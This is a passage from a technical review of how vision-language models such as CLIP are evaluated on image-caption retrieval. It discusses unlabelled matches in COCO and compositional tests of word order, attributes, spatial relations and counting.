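For example, "a boy jumping on his skateboard at the park" became "a boy in a helmet jumping on his skateboard at the park". They rewrote 11,050 COCO captions, which raised the average length from 10.2 to 12.6 words and the average number of adjectives from 0.62 to 1.28.

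The rule in the first step is questionable because CLIP can fail to find an image either when the caption is vague or when CLIP misinterprets a precise one. If it failed on "a man in a brown coat leads a white horse" because it mixed up the colours, the procedure would still label the caption as coarse and add a detail, perhaps that the man wears a hat. CLIP might then find the image by the hat. The procedure can therefore hide compositional failures.

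The new captions made retrieval easier. On the enlarged COCO pool, X-VLM's text-to-image R@1 was 38.8% with the original captions and 44.5% with the new ones. VSE++ rose from 10.5% to 12.9%, and the other three models improved as well, on both datasets and in both directions. Chen, Yao and Jin reasonably take this as proof that the new captions are finer-grained, but part of the gain comes from the filtering, which kept an added detail only if CLIP scored the longer caption at least as high as the shorter one for that image.

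More detailed captions make the test easier because each added detail is also an added keyword. Suppose a pool contains 20 pictures of a boy jumping on a skateboard in a park, and he wears a helmet in five of them. A model that only checks which things are present has a 1 in 20 chance of picking the right picture from a caption that doesn't mention the helmet, and a 1 in 5 chance from one that does, even if it can't tell who is wearing the helmet. A longer caption also gives the model more details to mix up, but a mix-up lowers recall only if the pool contains a picture that fits the mixed-up version.

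Hendriksen and colleagues also tested the detailed captions on their four dual encoders and again found higher recall. CLIP's text-to-image R@1 on Flickr30K rose from 19.3% to 24.9%, the largest relative gain. Across both datasets and all four models, their R@1 figures give an average gain of about 13% for text-to-image and 7% for image-to-text retrieval, though they state averages of 16% and 6%. CLIP's text-to-image recall on COCO is almost identical with either set of captions at every cutoff, which looks more like a mistake in the data than a finding.

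Their altered queries directly test whether the details work as keywords. If the benefit depended on how a model connects the details to the rest of the sentence, shuffling all the words should remove it. The table gives the sum of R@1, R@5 and R@10 for text-to-image retrieval on COCO. It omits CLIP because CLIP's COCO results are unreliable.

| Model | Original captions, intact | Detailed captions, intact | Original captions, shuffled | Detailed captions, shuffled |
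|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALIGN | 116.1 | 125.9 | 85.8 | 97.6 |
| AltCLIP | 115.2 | 126.1 | 88.4 | 98.9 |
| GroupViT | 52.8 | 59.6 | 41.9 | 46.8 |

The details add 9.8 points for ALIGN when the captions are intact and 11.8 when they are shuffled. For AltCLIP the gains are 10.8 and 10.5, and for GroupViT they are 6.9 and 4.9. Most or all of the benefit remains without word order. When every word except the nouns and adjectives is shuffled, ALIGN scores 116.6 with the detailed captions, as good as its score with the original captions intact.

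The gain comes from information that distinguishes one image from others, not from greater length alone. Hendriksen and colleagues also added statements to the captions that are always true and so give no information about the picture. On COCO, this lowered the summed recall of the same three models by 3% to 4%.

The paper also found that, on COCO, altering a query usually did less relative damage when the caption was detailed, and it suggests that the extra visual details make a model more robust to noise. This fits the keyword explanation, since a caption with more clues can lose some and still identify its image. On Flickr30K, detailed captions suffered less relative damage under only 5 of the 13 alterations, perhaps because Flickr30K's original captions were already more specific.

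### Two meanings of "fine-grained"

Chen, Yao and Jin report that models do worse on fine-grained tests, while Hendriksen and colleagues report that models do better, but the two papers changed different things. Hendriksen and colleagues describe MSCOCO-FG as a set of richer captions and use the standard test splits, so models apparently had to choose only among the original images. A more detailed caption gives the model more clues, which raises recall. Chen, Yao and Jin added tens of thousands of similar images. A harder distractor shares some of the clues with the match, which makes those clues useless and lowers recall. Of the two changes, only adding harder distractors can expose an error that the standard pool conceals.

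Even a harder distractor may not test arrangement. *Evaluating Text-to-Image Matching using Binary Image Selection (BISON)* tests whether a model can match a COCO caption to the correct one of two images with similar captions. Annotators chose captions that describe only one of the images, and two other annotators checked each choice. A bag-of-words model, which ignores word order, scored 80.5%, far above the roughly 50% expected if similar content were enough to test composition. Replacing its text encoder with one that uses word order raised the score to only 81.8%, and the best system reached 85.9%. The systems also ranked in nearly the same order as they did by R@1. A model without word order has to guess when two images differ only in arrangement, so a score of 80.5% means that at most about 39% of the pairs can be of that kind, and probably far fewer.

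*RoCOCO* (2023) makes the distractors harder in another way, by adding captions with one word replaced, such as "gun" for "umbrella", and images with part of an unrelated picture mixed in. In its tests, models often preferred the altered image to the original, even though people could easily see the difference. This exposes a weakness that the standard pools miss, but the altered captions still contain a different word, so a model that checks only for an umbrella would reject the "gun" caption.

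The correction step in MSCOCO-FG accidentally produced some distractors with compositional errors. VinVL had described a picture as "three chairs under a window on a orange train", and a student changed this to "three orange chairs under a window on a train". The two captions differ only in whether the train or the chairs are orange. Chen, Yao and Jin collected such pairs of wrong and corrected captions and asked each model to choose between them. Even the best models chose correctly less than 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some pairs tested other things, because VinVL's errors also included wrong details and bad grammar. But when the researchers looked at X-VLM's choices, they found that it handled single objects and their attributes well but struggled to tell which of two neighbouring objects an attribute belonged to.

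## How many of the recorded errors are real errors?

COCO lists only one image per caption, so R@1 counts an error even when the model's top-ranked image fits the caption as well as the listed one. We need to know how many of the recorded errors are actually correct answers before treating a score below 100% as evidence of weak compositional understanding.

### How a correct answer becomes an error

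Here is a made-up result for the caption "a giraffe stands in a field":

| Rank | Image | Score | Does the caption fit? | COCO label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Giraffe in a field, seen from the side | 0.33 | Yes | Mismatch |
| 2 | Giraffe in a field, seen from the front | 0.32 | Yes | Match |
| 3 | Giraffe in a zoo building | 0.26 | No | Mismatch |

A query scores zero at R@1 when the top-ranked image is an unlabelled match, meaning that it fits the caption but the dataset counts the pair as a mismatch. The model has made no mistake in these cases.

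If $k$ images fit a caption equally well, even a perfect reader has only a $1/k$ chance of choosing the one the dataset lists as correct. Suppose half the captions in a pool fit one image each and the other half fit four. The perfect reader's R@1 would be ½ × 1 + ½ × ¼, or 62.5%.

*Evaluating Text-to-Image Matching using Binary Image Selection (BISON)* (2019) reported that more than half of the errors it analysed in caption-based image retrieval were errors in the evaluation. *Probabilistic Embeddings for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (Chun et al., 2021) illustrated the problem with four baseball photographs and one caption from each. All 16 pairings are plausible, but COCO counts 12 as mismatches.

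The proposed remedy, Plausible Match, uses COCO's object labels to accept a pair when the query's image and the candidate's image contain the same object categories, or differ in at most one or two. Nobody has to look at the pairs, but the method rewards coarse alignment by design. For example, it would treat a man holding a racket and a man stepping over one as the same scene.

### Asking people to find the missing matches

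COCO's test set has about 125 million possible image-caption pairs, too many for people to check. Parekh, Baldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Crisscrossed Captions*, therefore selected pairs that were more likely to match. They used models to find pairs of images with similar captions and pairs of captions with similar images, and had people rate how alike the two images or captions were. They then paired the caption of one image with the other image, starting with the pairs rated most alike. Five people rated each new image-caption pair from 0 to 5, and an average of at least 3 counted as a match.

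Parekh and colleagues collected ratings for 267,095 pairs, including pairs of two images or two captions. Counting the extra matches raised recall by only one to three points. For example, the text-to-image R@1 of VSE++ rose from 30.3% to 32.5%. They also showed examples of matches that were still missing.

Chun, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *ECCV Caption*, searched more thoroughly, but for only some of the queries.

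1. They sampled 1,261 images and 1,333 captions from the COCO test set as queries, and kept the full test set as candidates.
2. Five models, including CLIP, each proposed their top five candidates for every query. This gave 46,424 different pairs.
3. Crowd workers judged 43,200 of these. They could answer "100% YES", "Partially YES, but", "Mostly NO, because" or "100% NO". Each batch of 20 pairs included a known match and a random mismatch to catch careless work.
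4. The researchers accepted the first two answers as matches, removed faulty captions such as "I am unable to see an image above", and added the matches from Crisscrossed Captions.

The result was an average of 17.9 matching captions per image, 3.6 times the five that COCO lists, and 8.5 matching images per caption, where COCO lists one. There may be more matches, because the workers saw only what the models had proposed.

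The new labels raise the smallest CLIP model's text-to-image R@1 from 30.4%, measured on all test captions with COCO's labels, to 68.1% on the sampled captions. BLIP's score rises from 64.3% to 93.5%.

But these figures are generous, because partial matches count as full matches. Workers gave a full yes to between 48% and 54% of the five models' first-ranked results, and a partial yes to about a third more. The instructions illustrate a partial yes with the caption "A gray horse grazing in a field on a sunny day" and a picture of two horses, one grey and one white. When workers said that a caption described the main objects wrongly, the most common reasons were quantity and colour. The corrected labels therefore count as correct some of the mistakes that a test of compositional understanding should catch.

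### What mAP@R measures

With several known matches per query, Chun and colleagues could also measure whether a model finds the rest of them. They recommend mAP@R (mean average precision at R), where $R$ is the number of matches for the query. For one query it is

$$\text{AP@}R=\frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{R}P(i)\,m_i,$$

where $m_i$ is 1 if the result at rank $i$ is a match and 0 otherwise, and $P(i)$ is the share of matches among the first $i$ results. The final score is the average over all queries.

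Suppose a caption has four matching images, and a model ranks matches first, third and fourth. The query scores (1 + 2/3 + 3/4)/4, or about 60%. If only the first of the top four results is a match, the query scores 25%. R@1 is 100% in both cases.

Chun and colleagues ranked 25 models by mAP@R on the new labels and by COCO R@1, then compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. With R@1 computed on pools of 1,000 images, τ was 0.47. Ignoring ties, this means the two measures put roughly 80 of the 300 possible pairs of models in opposite orders. With the full pool of 5,000 images, τ was 0.39.

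The new labels explain only part of this disagreement. When R@1 was used with both sets of labels, τ was 0.72 for the smaller pools, so much of the reordering comes from the switch to mAP@R. Crisscrossed Captions hardly changed the ranking, as its R@1 had a τ of 1.00 with COCO's on the full pool.

A low correlation with R@1 doesn't make mAP@R a better test of composition. A model that places every zebra picture close to every zebra caption may find most of the matches without distinguishing how the zebras are arranged. The paper also cites a preference survey in support of mAP@R, but the raw counts it prints don't match the order of preference it reports.

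### The models that propose the matches

Using models to propose candidates saves labour, but it makes the labels depend on which models were used. If none of the five models proposes a matching image, the pair stays labelled a mismatch, and a new model that retrieves the image loses points for a correct answer.

Chun and colleagues measured this effect by rebuilding the labels from each model's proposals alone, giving half credit for partial matches. PCME, the model from the 2021 paper, had a text-to-image R@1 of 77.3% with labels from its own proposals and 44.1% with labels from CLIP's. On every set of labels, the model whose proposals were used came first or tied for first.

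Combining proposals from several models reduced the bias, measured as distance from the labels based on all five. That distance must shrink to zero as more of the five are included, so it doesn't measure the bias that remains in the full set. Three of the five models had learned to match images and captions from COCO alone, so the labels may favour similar models over CLIP. The larger CLIP model, ViT-L/14, scores higher than PCME on COCO R@1 (46.4% to 38.0%, averaged over both directions) but lower on mAP@R (28.0% to 37.1%). We can't tell how much of that reversal is due to the choice of annotating models.

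### Checking the errors directly

Stone, Soltau and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Visual Composition through Improved Semantic Guidance*, checked errors by hand instead of relabelling the dataset. They had trained a CLIP-style model on a billion web images with detailed, machine-written captions. Its text-to-image R@1 on COCO was 56.3%, compared with 37.8% for CLIP, which was a smaller improvement than they had expected.

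Stone and colleagues drew 500 of the model's recorded errors at random and asked three people whether each retrieved image was an appropriate match for the caption. The majority accepted 70.2% of the images and rejected 29.8%. One caption described a cheese pizza on a plate on a table, and the model had retrieved a different picture of the same scene. They conclude that most of the recorded errors come from label noise and from images or captions that are too similar.

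If the sample is representative, about 30% of the recorded errors are real. The model failed 43.7% of queries, so real errors would make up about 13% of all queries, and the model would have returned an acceptable image for the other 87% or so. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable because the caption misdescribed its own photograph and fitted no image in the pool.

*It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve* (Beňová, Gregor and Šimko, 2026), a more recent check, found a smaller share of false errors. It used OpenAI's o3 model to judge six models' results for 100 captions and 100 images from another set of 5,000 COCO photographs. The table gives the percentage of queries whose first result counts as correct.

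| Model | Caption queries, COCO labels | Caption queries, o3 | Image queries, COCO labels | Image queries, o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 42 | 63 | 57 | 74 |
| BLIP-2 | 22 | 40 | 39 | 67 |
| FLAVA | 58 | 68 | 49 | 66 |
| SigLIP2 | 65 | 76 | 67 | 78 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, adapted | 44 | 60 | 51 | 68 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embed | 61 | 74 | 69 | 93 |

For caption queries, o3's judgements remove only about a quarter to a third of the recorded errors, compared with 70% in the 2024 check. Part of the difference is probably because o3 is stricter. On a sample of 709 pairs, it missed about a third of the matches that a human expert accepted. The models and captions also differ, and each percentage is uncertain by five to ten points because it is based on 100 queries. Both checks found many false errors and many real ones, but they don't give a single rate that we could subtract from every model's score.

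### Why the gap to 100% doesn't measure compositional failure

A model with an R@1 of 60% on COCO is marked wrong on 40% of queries, but that 40% is not its rate of compositional failure. Some of those errors are unlabelled matches, some come from faulty captions, and some are real mistakes that may have nothing to do with composition, such as confusing a sink with a toilet. Stone and colleagues did not sort the real errors by type, so their 29.8% is not a rate of compositional failure either.

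When several images fit a caption, a model can also close part of the gap by learning which details crowd workers usually mention, without getting better at composition. A worker who saw a rainbow over a herd of zebras would probably have mentioned it, so a caption that mentions only zebras in a field more likely belongs to a picture without a rainbow. This helps the model find the listed image, but doesn't show whether it knows who does what to whom.

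When Stone and colleagues trained their model on randomly selected sentences from the long captions instead of the full text, COCO R@1 rose from 51.9% to 56.3%. The images and the facts in the captions were the same, so a likely reason is that the shorter texts were more like COCO's captions.

Training aimed at composition had a smaller effect on COCO. Stone and colleagues fine-tuned the model with hard negatives, wrong captions that differ from the right one in a meaningful detail. Its accuracy on Yuksekgonul and colleagues' relation pairs, where guessing scores 50%, rose from 65% to 93%, while its COCO R@1 rose only from 51.9% to 54.1%. Part of the gain on the pairs may come from learning which captions sound plausible, but a large change on a compositional test can still come with little change in COCO retrieval.

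### Longer captions and the DOCCI test

To reduce the ambiguity, Stone and colleagues turned to DOCCI (Descriptions of Connected and Contrasting Images), a set of 14,847 photographs with human-written descriptions averaging 136 words. The set deliberately includes images that differ slightly in pose, orientation, background or action. *DOCCI* (2024), the paper that introduced the set, reports a test in which three annotators checked whether each of 1,000 descriptions singled out its image among four similar distractors. They nearly always agreed that it did, and the paper's researchers attributed the exceptions to annotator mistakes.

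On the 5,000 test images, CLIP had a text-to-image R@1 of 58.4% and the new model had 94.5%. On the whole set, they scored 46.2% and 89.7%. The new model fails on nearly 44% of COCO queries, which suggests that vague captions cause many of its errors there.

DOCCI handles unlabelled matches better than COCO, but its long descriptions also give a model many more keywords. Before fine-tuning on hard negatives, Stone and colleagues' model scored 91.6% on the full DOCCI set but only 65% on the relation pairs. Fine-tuning raised the relation score to 93% and lowered the DOCCI score to 88.1%. A model can therefore score well on DOCCI and still be weak on relations, at least as measured by those pairs.

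### Denser pools need more checking

Adding similar images to a pool makes it more likely to contain a rearranged version of the right scene, but also other images that fit the caption. Suppose five of 5,000 images fit "a giraffe stands in a field". Even a model that understood the caption perfectly would have to guess among the five, and would pick the one listed as correct 20% of the time. If we added 20 more pictures of giraffes in fields, that rate would fall to 4%. MSCOCO-FG has this weakness because its extra photographs are unchecked.

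Beňová and colleagues found an extreme case when they turned SVO-Probes, a test of subjects, verbs and objects, into a retrieval pool of 13,285 images. Under the dataset's labels, the first result was correct for 6% to 21% of the sampled queries, depending on the model and retrieval direction. Human judges accepted the first result for 54% to 90%. Verb errors were the most common type among the wrong results in the top ten for every model. The pool therefore exposed real weaknesses, but the original labels also counted many acceptable results as errors.

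Newer tests can still count correct matches as errors. *Can Frontier LLMs Match Natively Multimodal Embeddings?* (2026) builds sets of similar distractors from Flickr30K but counts only the caption's own image as correct. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports many unlabelled matches in NegBench, an automatically built test of captions that mention what is absent from an image. The paper proposes using a multimodal language model as the judge, which is cheaper than paying people but makes the score depend on how that model interprets the image. *BISON* used human checks instead, which are affordable when each caption has only two candidate images.

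## How do models fail on word order, attributes, relations and counting?

A retrieval pool seldom contains two candidates that differ only in arrangement, so researchers have built tests in which every item offers that choice. The simplest design has one image and two captions, one true and one altered. The model passes the item if it gives the true caption the higher score:

$$s(v,t_{\text{true}})>s(v,t_{\text{altered}}).$$

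Random guessing is right 50% of the time with two captions and 20% with five. A dual encoder uses the same cosine score here as in retrieval.

When both captions contain the same words, a bag-of-words model can only pick at random, so its accuracy is near 50%. If a model reliably picks the correct caption for a share $k$ of the items and picks at random for the rest, its accuracy is $k+(1-k)/2$. An accuracy of 62% therefore corresponds to reliably answering about a quarter of the items. A model that scores far below 50% must be responding to the altered detail, because random picks would not be wrong so consistently.

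Some altered captions sound so odd that a model could reject them without the image, which can inflate the scores below.

### The ARO benchmark

Yuksekgonul and colleagues published ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order) in the same 2022 paper as their shuffling experiment. Its attribute and relation items come from Visual Genome, a collection of over 100,000 photographs with annotations of the objects, their attributes and their relations. The researchers generated the items automatically:

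1. They looked for pairs of different objects that each took up at least a quarter of the photograph's width and height.
2. They cropped the photograph to the smallest box that contained both objects.
3. They put the annotations into a fixed sentence, such as "the [object] is [relation] [object]".
4. They made the altered caption by swapping the two objects or, in the attribute items, the two attributes.
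5. They dropped relations such as "near" and "next to", which stay true when the objects trade places.

This gave 23,937 relation items and 28,748 attribute items. Two further tasks use captions from COCO and Flickr30K to test word order. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Task | Chance | CLIP | BLIP | X-VLM | Flava |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word order, COCO | 20 | 46.0 | 32.1 | 36.2 | 3.9 |
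| Word order, Flickr30K | 20 | 59.5 | 36.9 | 47.3 | 12.9 |
| Attributes | 50 | 62 | 88 | 87 | 73 |
| Relations | 50 | 59 | 59 | 73 | 24 |

No model does well on everything. BLIP is the best of the four on attributes but does worse than CLIP on word order, so a single score for "compositional understanding" would hide such differences.

### Word order

In the word-order tasks, the model receives an image, its original caption and four shuffled versions of that caption, made with the milder shuffles from the retrieval experiment. A person could often pick the original without looking at the image, because shuffled versions such as "scene with remarkable a ball blue a green behind chair" are ungrammatical.

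The models still choose wrongly most of the time on COCO. BLIP picks the original caption rather than a scrambled copy in 32.1% of items, against 46.0% for CLIP. Yet BLIP is much better at COCO retrieval, where it has to find the right caption among 25,010. Its image-to-text R@1 is 81.4%, against 50.3% for CLIP. This is direct evidence that a high COCO retrieval score can go with weak sensitivity to word order.

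Yuksekgonul and colleagues conclude that the models have little or no preference for correctly formed sentences. This fits BLIP fairly well, but it fits CLIP less well, because CLIP picks the original Flickr30K caption about three times as often as chance. It doesn't fit Flava either. On COCO, Flava scores a shuffled caption above the original in 96% of items, compared with 80% for a model with no preference. Flava's score therefore depends on word order, but it tends to favour the wrong order. The paper doesn't explain why.

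### Attributes

A typical attribute item shows a cat and a door. The true caption is "the crouched cat and the open door", and the altered one swaps the two adjectives. Both captions name the same objects and attributes, so the model has to match each attribute to its object. CLIP scores 62%, only a little better than guessing. BLIP and X-VLM reach 88% and 87%, so not all vision-language models fail this way.

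CLIP is much better at recognising attributes than at binding them. *What's "up" with vision-language models?* (Kamath, Hessel and Chang, 2023) tested two sizes of CLIP and two variants of it on photographs edited so that a household object appeared in red, yellow, green or blue. Given four captions that differed only in the colour, all the models chose the right one every time. *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval* (Kargi, Uselis and Oh, 2026) reports that CLIP scores 84.2% on ColorFoil, a benchmark that replaces a colour word in the caption with a different colour.

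A model can pass such tests by checking whether the colour in the caption appears in the picture. This check does not help with an ARO item, because the picture contains both colours and the captions differ only in which object each colour describes.

The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because ARO includes attributes such as "wood", "small" and "open", which may be harder to see than the colour of a mug. Some of CLIP's errors on ARO could therefore be failures to recognise an attribute rather than to bind it.

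### Relations

The relation items swap the two objects around a relation such as "behind". ARO covers 48 relations, and some are far more common than others. Here are the results for the most frequent ones, in percent:

| Relation | Items | CLIP | BLIP | X-VLM | Flava |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| to the left of | 7,741 | 49 | 51 | 52 | 50 |
| to the right of | 7,741 | 49 | 49 | 52 | 51 |
| on | 1,684 | 52 | 76 | 86 | 12 |
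| wearing | 949 | 47 | 48 | 68 | 64 |
| in | 708 | 63 | 72 | 73 | 9 |
| in front of | 588 | 54 | 55 | 66 | 78 |
| behind | 574 | 56 | 77 | 82 | 28 |

"To the left of" and "to the right of" make up 15,482 of the 23,937 items, or 65%. Every model scores between 49% and 52% on both, which is close to guessing, even though X-VLM scores 86% on "on" and 82% on "behind".

The headline scores hide this because they average over relations rather than items. "To the left of" counts no more than "feeding", which has only ten items. Even if X-VLM had answered every other item correctly, its 52% on left and right would have kept its accuracy over all items below 70%, yet its reported score is 73%. The average also gives noisy results a lot of weight. CLIP scores 90% on "feeding" and 10% on "grazing on", but with ten items each, neither score is strong evidence of how well it handles the verb.

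The equal counts for left and right suggest that each pair of objects appears twice, once as "the dog is to the left of the chair" and once as "the chair is to the right of the dog". If so, a model that always picks the caption beginning with the dog would get one right and one wrong. Any such preference would cancel out, so the model could raise its score only by using the picture. That would make these items a cleaner test than those with "on" or "wearing", where one order is usually more plausible, such as a man wearing a shirt rather than a shirt wearing a man.

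Yuksekgonul and colleagues also find that BLIP does better on spatial relations (66%) than on verbs (56%), while CLIP does slightly better on verbs (61%) than on spatial relations (56%). For an image of a horse eating grass, BLIP chooses "the grass is eating the horse" with a probability of 81%.

As in the word-order tasks, Flava is far below chance and tends to rate the wrong order higher. It scores 2% on "riding", so when an image shows a man riding a horse, it nearly always gives the higher score to the caption in which the horse rides the man.

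### Spatial words in controlled photographs

Photographs usually show mugs on tables rather than under them, so a model could often pick the right preposition by choosing the most common one. Kamath and colleagues removed this shortcut by taking their own photographs. Their benchmark, What'sUp, has 820 pictures in 205 sets of four, and each set shows the same two objects in four positions. In about half of the sets, an object such as a mug appears on, under, to the left of and to the right of a piece of furniture such as a table. In the rest, both objects stand on a black tabletop, with one in front of, behind, to the left of or to the right of the other.

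The model chooses among four captions that differ only in the preposition, so guessing gives 25%. People with some training in language processing got all of a sample of 100 right. None of the 18 models reached 50%:

| Model | One photograph | Opposite pair, furniture | Opposite pair, tabletop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 31.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 26.1 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
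| BLIP fine-tuned for COCO retrieval | 32.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| X-VLM fine-tuned for COCO retrieval | 42.1 | 17.0 | 15.7 |
| BLIP fine-tuned to answer questions | 47.8 | 44.2 | 21.1 |

In the pair columns, a model succeeds only if it is right on two photographs with opposite prepositions, such as the mug on the table and the mug under it. A model that guesses independently on each photograph succeeds on one pair in sixteen. CLIP does slightly better than guessing on single photographs but much worse on pairs, probably because it often picks the same preposition whatever the photograph shows. A model that always answers "on" gets a quarter of the single photographs right in a balanced set, but it never gets both photographs in an opposite pair right. When Kamath and colleagues looked at the errors, they found that some models gave the same one or two prepositions for every input.

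The pair scores therefore show that CLIP's 31.0% overstates how well it uses the picture. No model succeeded on more than 3% of the complete sets of four.

What'sUp is small and its scenes are unusual, so the same paper also includes tests made from ordinary photographs. COCO-spatial has 2,687 images from COCO's validation set, each with two captions that differ in a preposition. The smaller CLIP model scores 47.4% and the larger one 49.5%, while people score 97.3%. CLIP therefore also fails on images from the dataset used in the retrieval tests, and unusual object positions alone can't explain the failure. X-VLM fine-tuned for COCO retrieval scores 71.0%.

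One reason for these results may be that people seldom write down where things are. Kamath and colleagues searched the English captions in LAION-2B, a web collection used to train an open version of CLIP, for 12 spatial expressions such as "under" and "in front of". After they removed non-spatial uses such as "under $25", the expressions appeared in 0.22% of captions. "To the left of" appeared in about one caption in 200,000. The words are also ambiguous. For example, "left" can mean the viewer's left or the left of a person in the picture.

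A small experiment suggests that some of the failure comes from the wording. Kamath and colleagues took the tabletop photographs with one object behind another and tested whether two CLIP models trained on LAION could identify which object was behind. The models averaged 52% with captions of the form "a mug behind a bowl" and 67% with "a bowl with a mug in the background". "Background" appears in 0.84% of LAION captions, far more often than "behind". The models seem to have some information about depth that they don't use when the caption says "behind". The researchers found no other common word that helped in the same way, so wording probably doesn't explain the failures on left and right.

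### False details added to a true caption

All the tests so far rearrange or replace part of a caption. Kargi and colleagues instead add a false detail to a short, true description. They call the result a half-truth, and a model should score it lower than the short description. For a picture of elephants near a log, the short description could be "elephants", and the half-truth could be a longer caption that puts the elephants away from the log.

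They built the test from captions in COCO and in a web collection called CC3M:

1. A language model split each caption into entities, such as "a brown horse", and relations, such as "person riding horse".
2. It altered each part slightly to make it false, for example by changing the colour or swapping the rider and the horse.
3. The researchers took one true entity as the short caption, and made the half-truth by adding one altered part with "and".
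4. Two other AI models checked the results against the images and proposed replacements for poor items. The researchers then looked at every remaining item themselves and threw out additions that were true or ambiguous.

This left 1,437 items, each a choice between two captions. The table shows how often each model preferred the short, true caption on the 509 items made from COCO with the language model Qwen. CS-CLIP is Kargi and colleagues' own fine-tuned version of CLIP, and FSC-CLIP is an earlier fine-tuned version.

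| Model | All | False entity added | False relation added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| CLIP | 34.0 | 40.2 | 27.8 |
| FSC-CLIP | 61.3 | 70.9 | 51.8 |
| CS-CLIP | 76.4 | 73.6 | 79.2 |

CLIP scores the half-truth above the short caption in about two thirds of cases, and in nearly three quarters when the added detail is a relation. Coarse alignment would produce this pattern. The false relations change the relation word or swap the roles, but they still name objects that are in the picture. In the elephant example, the half-truth mentions the log and the short caption doesn't, so a model that only checks which objects are present finds one more match and gives the half-truth a higher score. The added false entities were usually objects that weren't in the picture, which could lower the score from such a model.

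CLIP might also score longer captions higher whether or not they are true. To check for this, Kargi and colleagues made a third caption by adding a true detail to the short caption instead of a false one. The correct ranking puts the caption with the true detail first, the short caption second and the one with the false detail last. Random ranking gives this order one time in six (16.7%). CLIP gives it in 18.9% of cases, and in 11.8% when the added detail is a relation.

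CLIP ranks the short caption above the half-truth in 34.0% of cases, but puts all three captions in the right order in only 18.9%. In the other 15.1%, it ranks the short caption above both the half-truth and the caption with the true detail. Close to half of its apparent successes may therefore come from a preference for the shorter caption on that item rather than from detecting the false detail.

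CS-CLIP gets all three in the right order in 58.2% of cases, so its gain on the main test isn't just due to a bias towards short captions. But it was trained on altered caption parts that the same language model generated from COCO captions. When a different language model, Mistral, wrote the false details, CS-CLIP's accuracy fell from 76.4% to 67.2%. On CC3M it scored 66.2%, just below FSC-CLIP, which was trained on CC3M and scored 67.5%. Some of CS-CLIP's advantage on the main test therefore seems to come from familiarity with this kind of item.

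The half-truth test also shows an error that text-to-image retrieval can't reveal directly. Text-to-image retrieval ranks images against one fixed caption, so the result doesn't depend on whether a different caption would have scored higher with the right image. In image-to-text retrieval, the error could lower recall if the pool contained a longer, partly false caption about the same things.

### Counting

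In a counting test, the altered caption gives a different number of objects. In *VALSE*, Parcalabescu, Cafagna and colleagues (2021) built three such tests from questions and answers about COCO images. They turned each "how many" question and its answer into a statement, such as "There are four zebras", then changed the number to make a false version. They kept an item only if at least two of three annotators agreed that the original statement was true and the altered one false.

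The tests differ in which numbers they use. The last two columns give accuracy in percent, and guessing would score 50%. ViLBERT 12-in-1 is an older model that processes image and text jointly.

| Test | True number | False number | Items | CLIP | ViLBERT 12-in-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | any, in equal shares | any, in equal shares | 868 | 62.1 | 76.7 |
| Small numbers | 0 to 3 | 0 to 3 | 900 | 62.5 | 80.2 |
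| Adversarial | 4 or more | 0 to 3 | 691 | 57.5 | 77.3 |

The adversarial test detects models that are biased towards small numbers because those are more common in training. CLIP scores five points lower on it than on the small-number test. LXMERT, another older model, falls from 69.2% to 42.6%, so its success with small numbers probably owed a lot to this bias. CLIP also has trouble telling one object from several, scoring 56.2% on VALSE items such as "some flowers" against "exactly one flower".

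In other parts of VALSE, CLIP scores 66.9% at telling whether something is present at all ("there are no animals shown"), and 52.1% and 49.7% on two tests of what a pronoun refers to, but 88.8% on an older set of items in which one noun in the caption is wrong. The models tested on VALSE were generally good at recognising which objects were present and weaker at the rest, as critics of retrieval scores would expect.

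Ordinary captions do little to teach a model to count. Most COCO captions contain no quantifier, and a writer can avoid counting people by saying "a group of people". When a caption does give an exact number, the model usually doesn't need it to find the picture. "Three zebras drink from a river" has only one likely match in most retrieval pools, and the number matters only if another photograph shows two or four zebras drinking.

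The same is true in training, where CLIP learns by telling the right caption from the others in a large batch. Kamath and colleagues argue that a batch of 32,000 pairs probably contains several breeds of dog, so the model has to learn what a Bernese mountain dog looks like. But the batch is unlikely to contain two captions that differ only in a preposition. Captions that differ only in a number are probably just as rare.

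*Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* (2023) supplies the missing competitor. For each training image with a reliable number in its caption, the method makes a false copy of the caption with a different number. It then adds a counting term to CLIP's usual training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

$$L=L_{\text{CLIP}}+\lambda L_{\text{count}},$$

$$L_{\text{count}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(i_k\cdot t_k)}{\exp(i_k\cdot t_k)+\exp(i_k\cdot t_k^{\text{CF}})}.$$

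Here $i_k$ is the image vector, $t_k$ is the vector of the true caption, $t_k^{\text{CF}}$ is the vector of the caption with the wrong number, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the counting term. If the model gives both captions the same score, the fraction is one half and the item adds 0.69 to the sum. The item's contribution approaches zero only as the true caption's score rises above the false one's. The captions are otherwise identical, so only the number can produce that difference. *CountCLIP* (2024), a reproduction of the method, explains that the false captions appear only in the counting term so that their influence is easier to control.

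The 2023 paper also introduced CountBench, a set of 540 web images whose captions spell out a number from two to ten. The model scores nine versions of each caption, one for each number, and must give the correct version the highest score, so random guessing is right 11% of the time. This task is harder than VALSE's, because a model that can only tell few from many will often choose correctly between two and eight but not between seven and eight.

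*Synthesize, Diagnose, and Optimize* (2023) applies the same idea to other properties. Its benchmark, SPEC, uses synthetic scenes and has six parts: absolute size, relative size, absolute position, relative position, existence and count. Each item has a set of images that differ in only one of these respects, and a matching set of captions. A model can be tested on choosing a caption for an image or an image for a caption. The sets have between two and nine candidates, so chance accuracy ranges from 50% to 11%.

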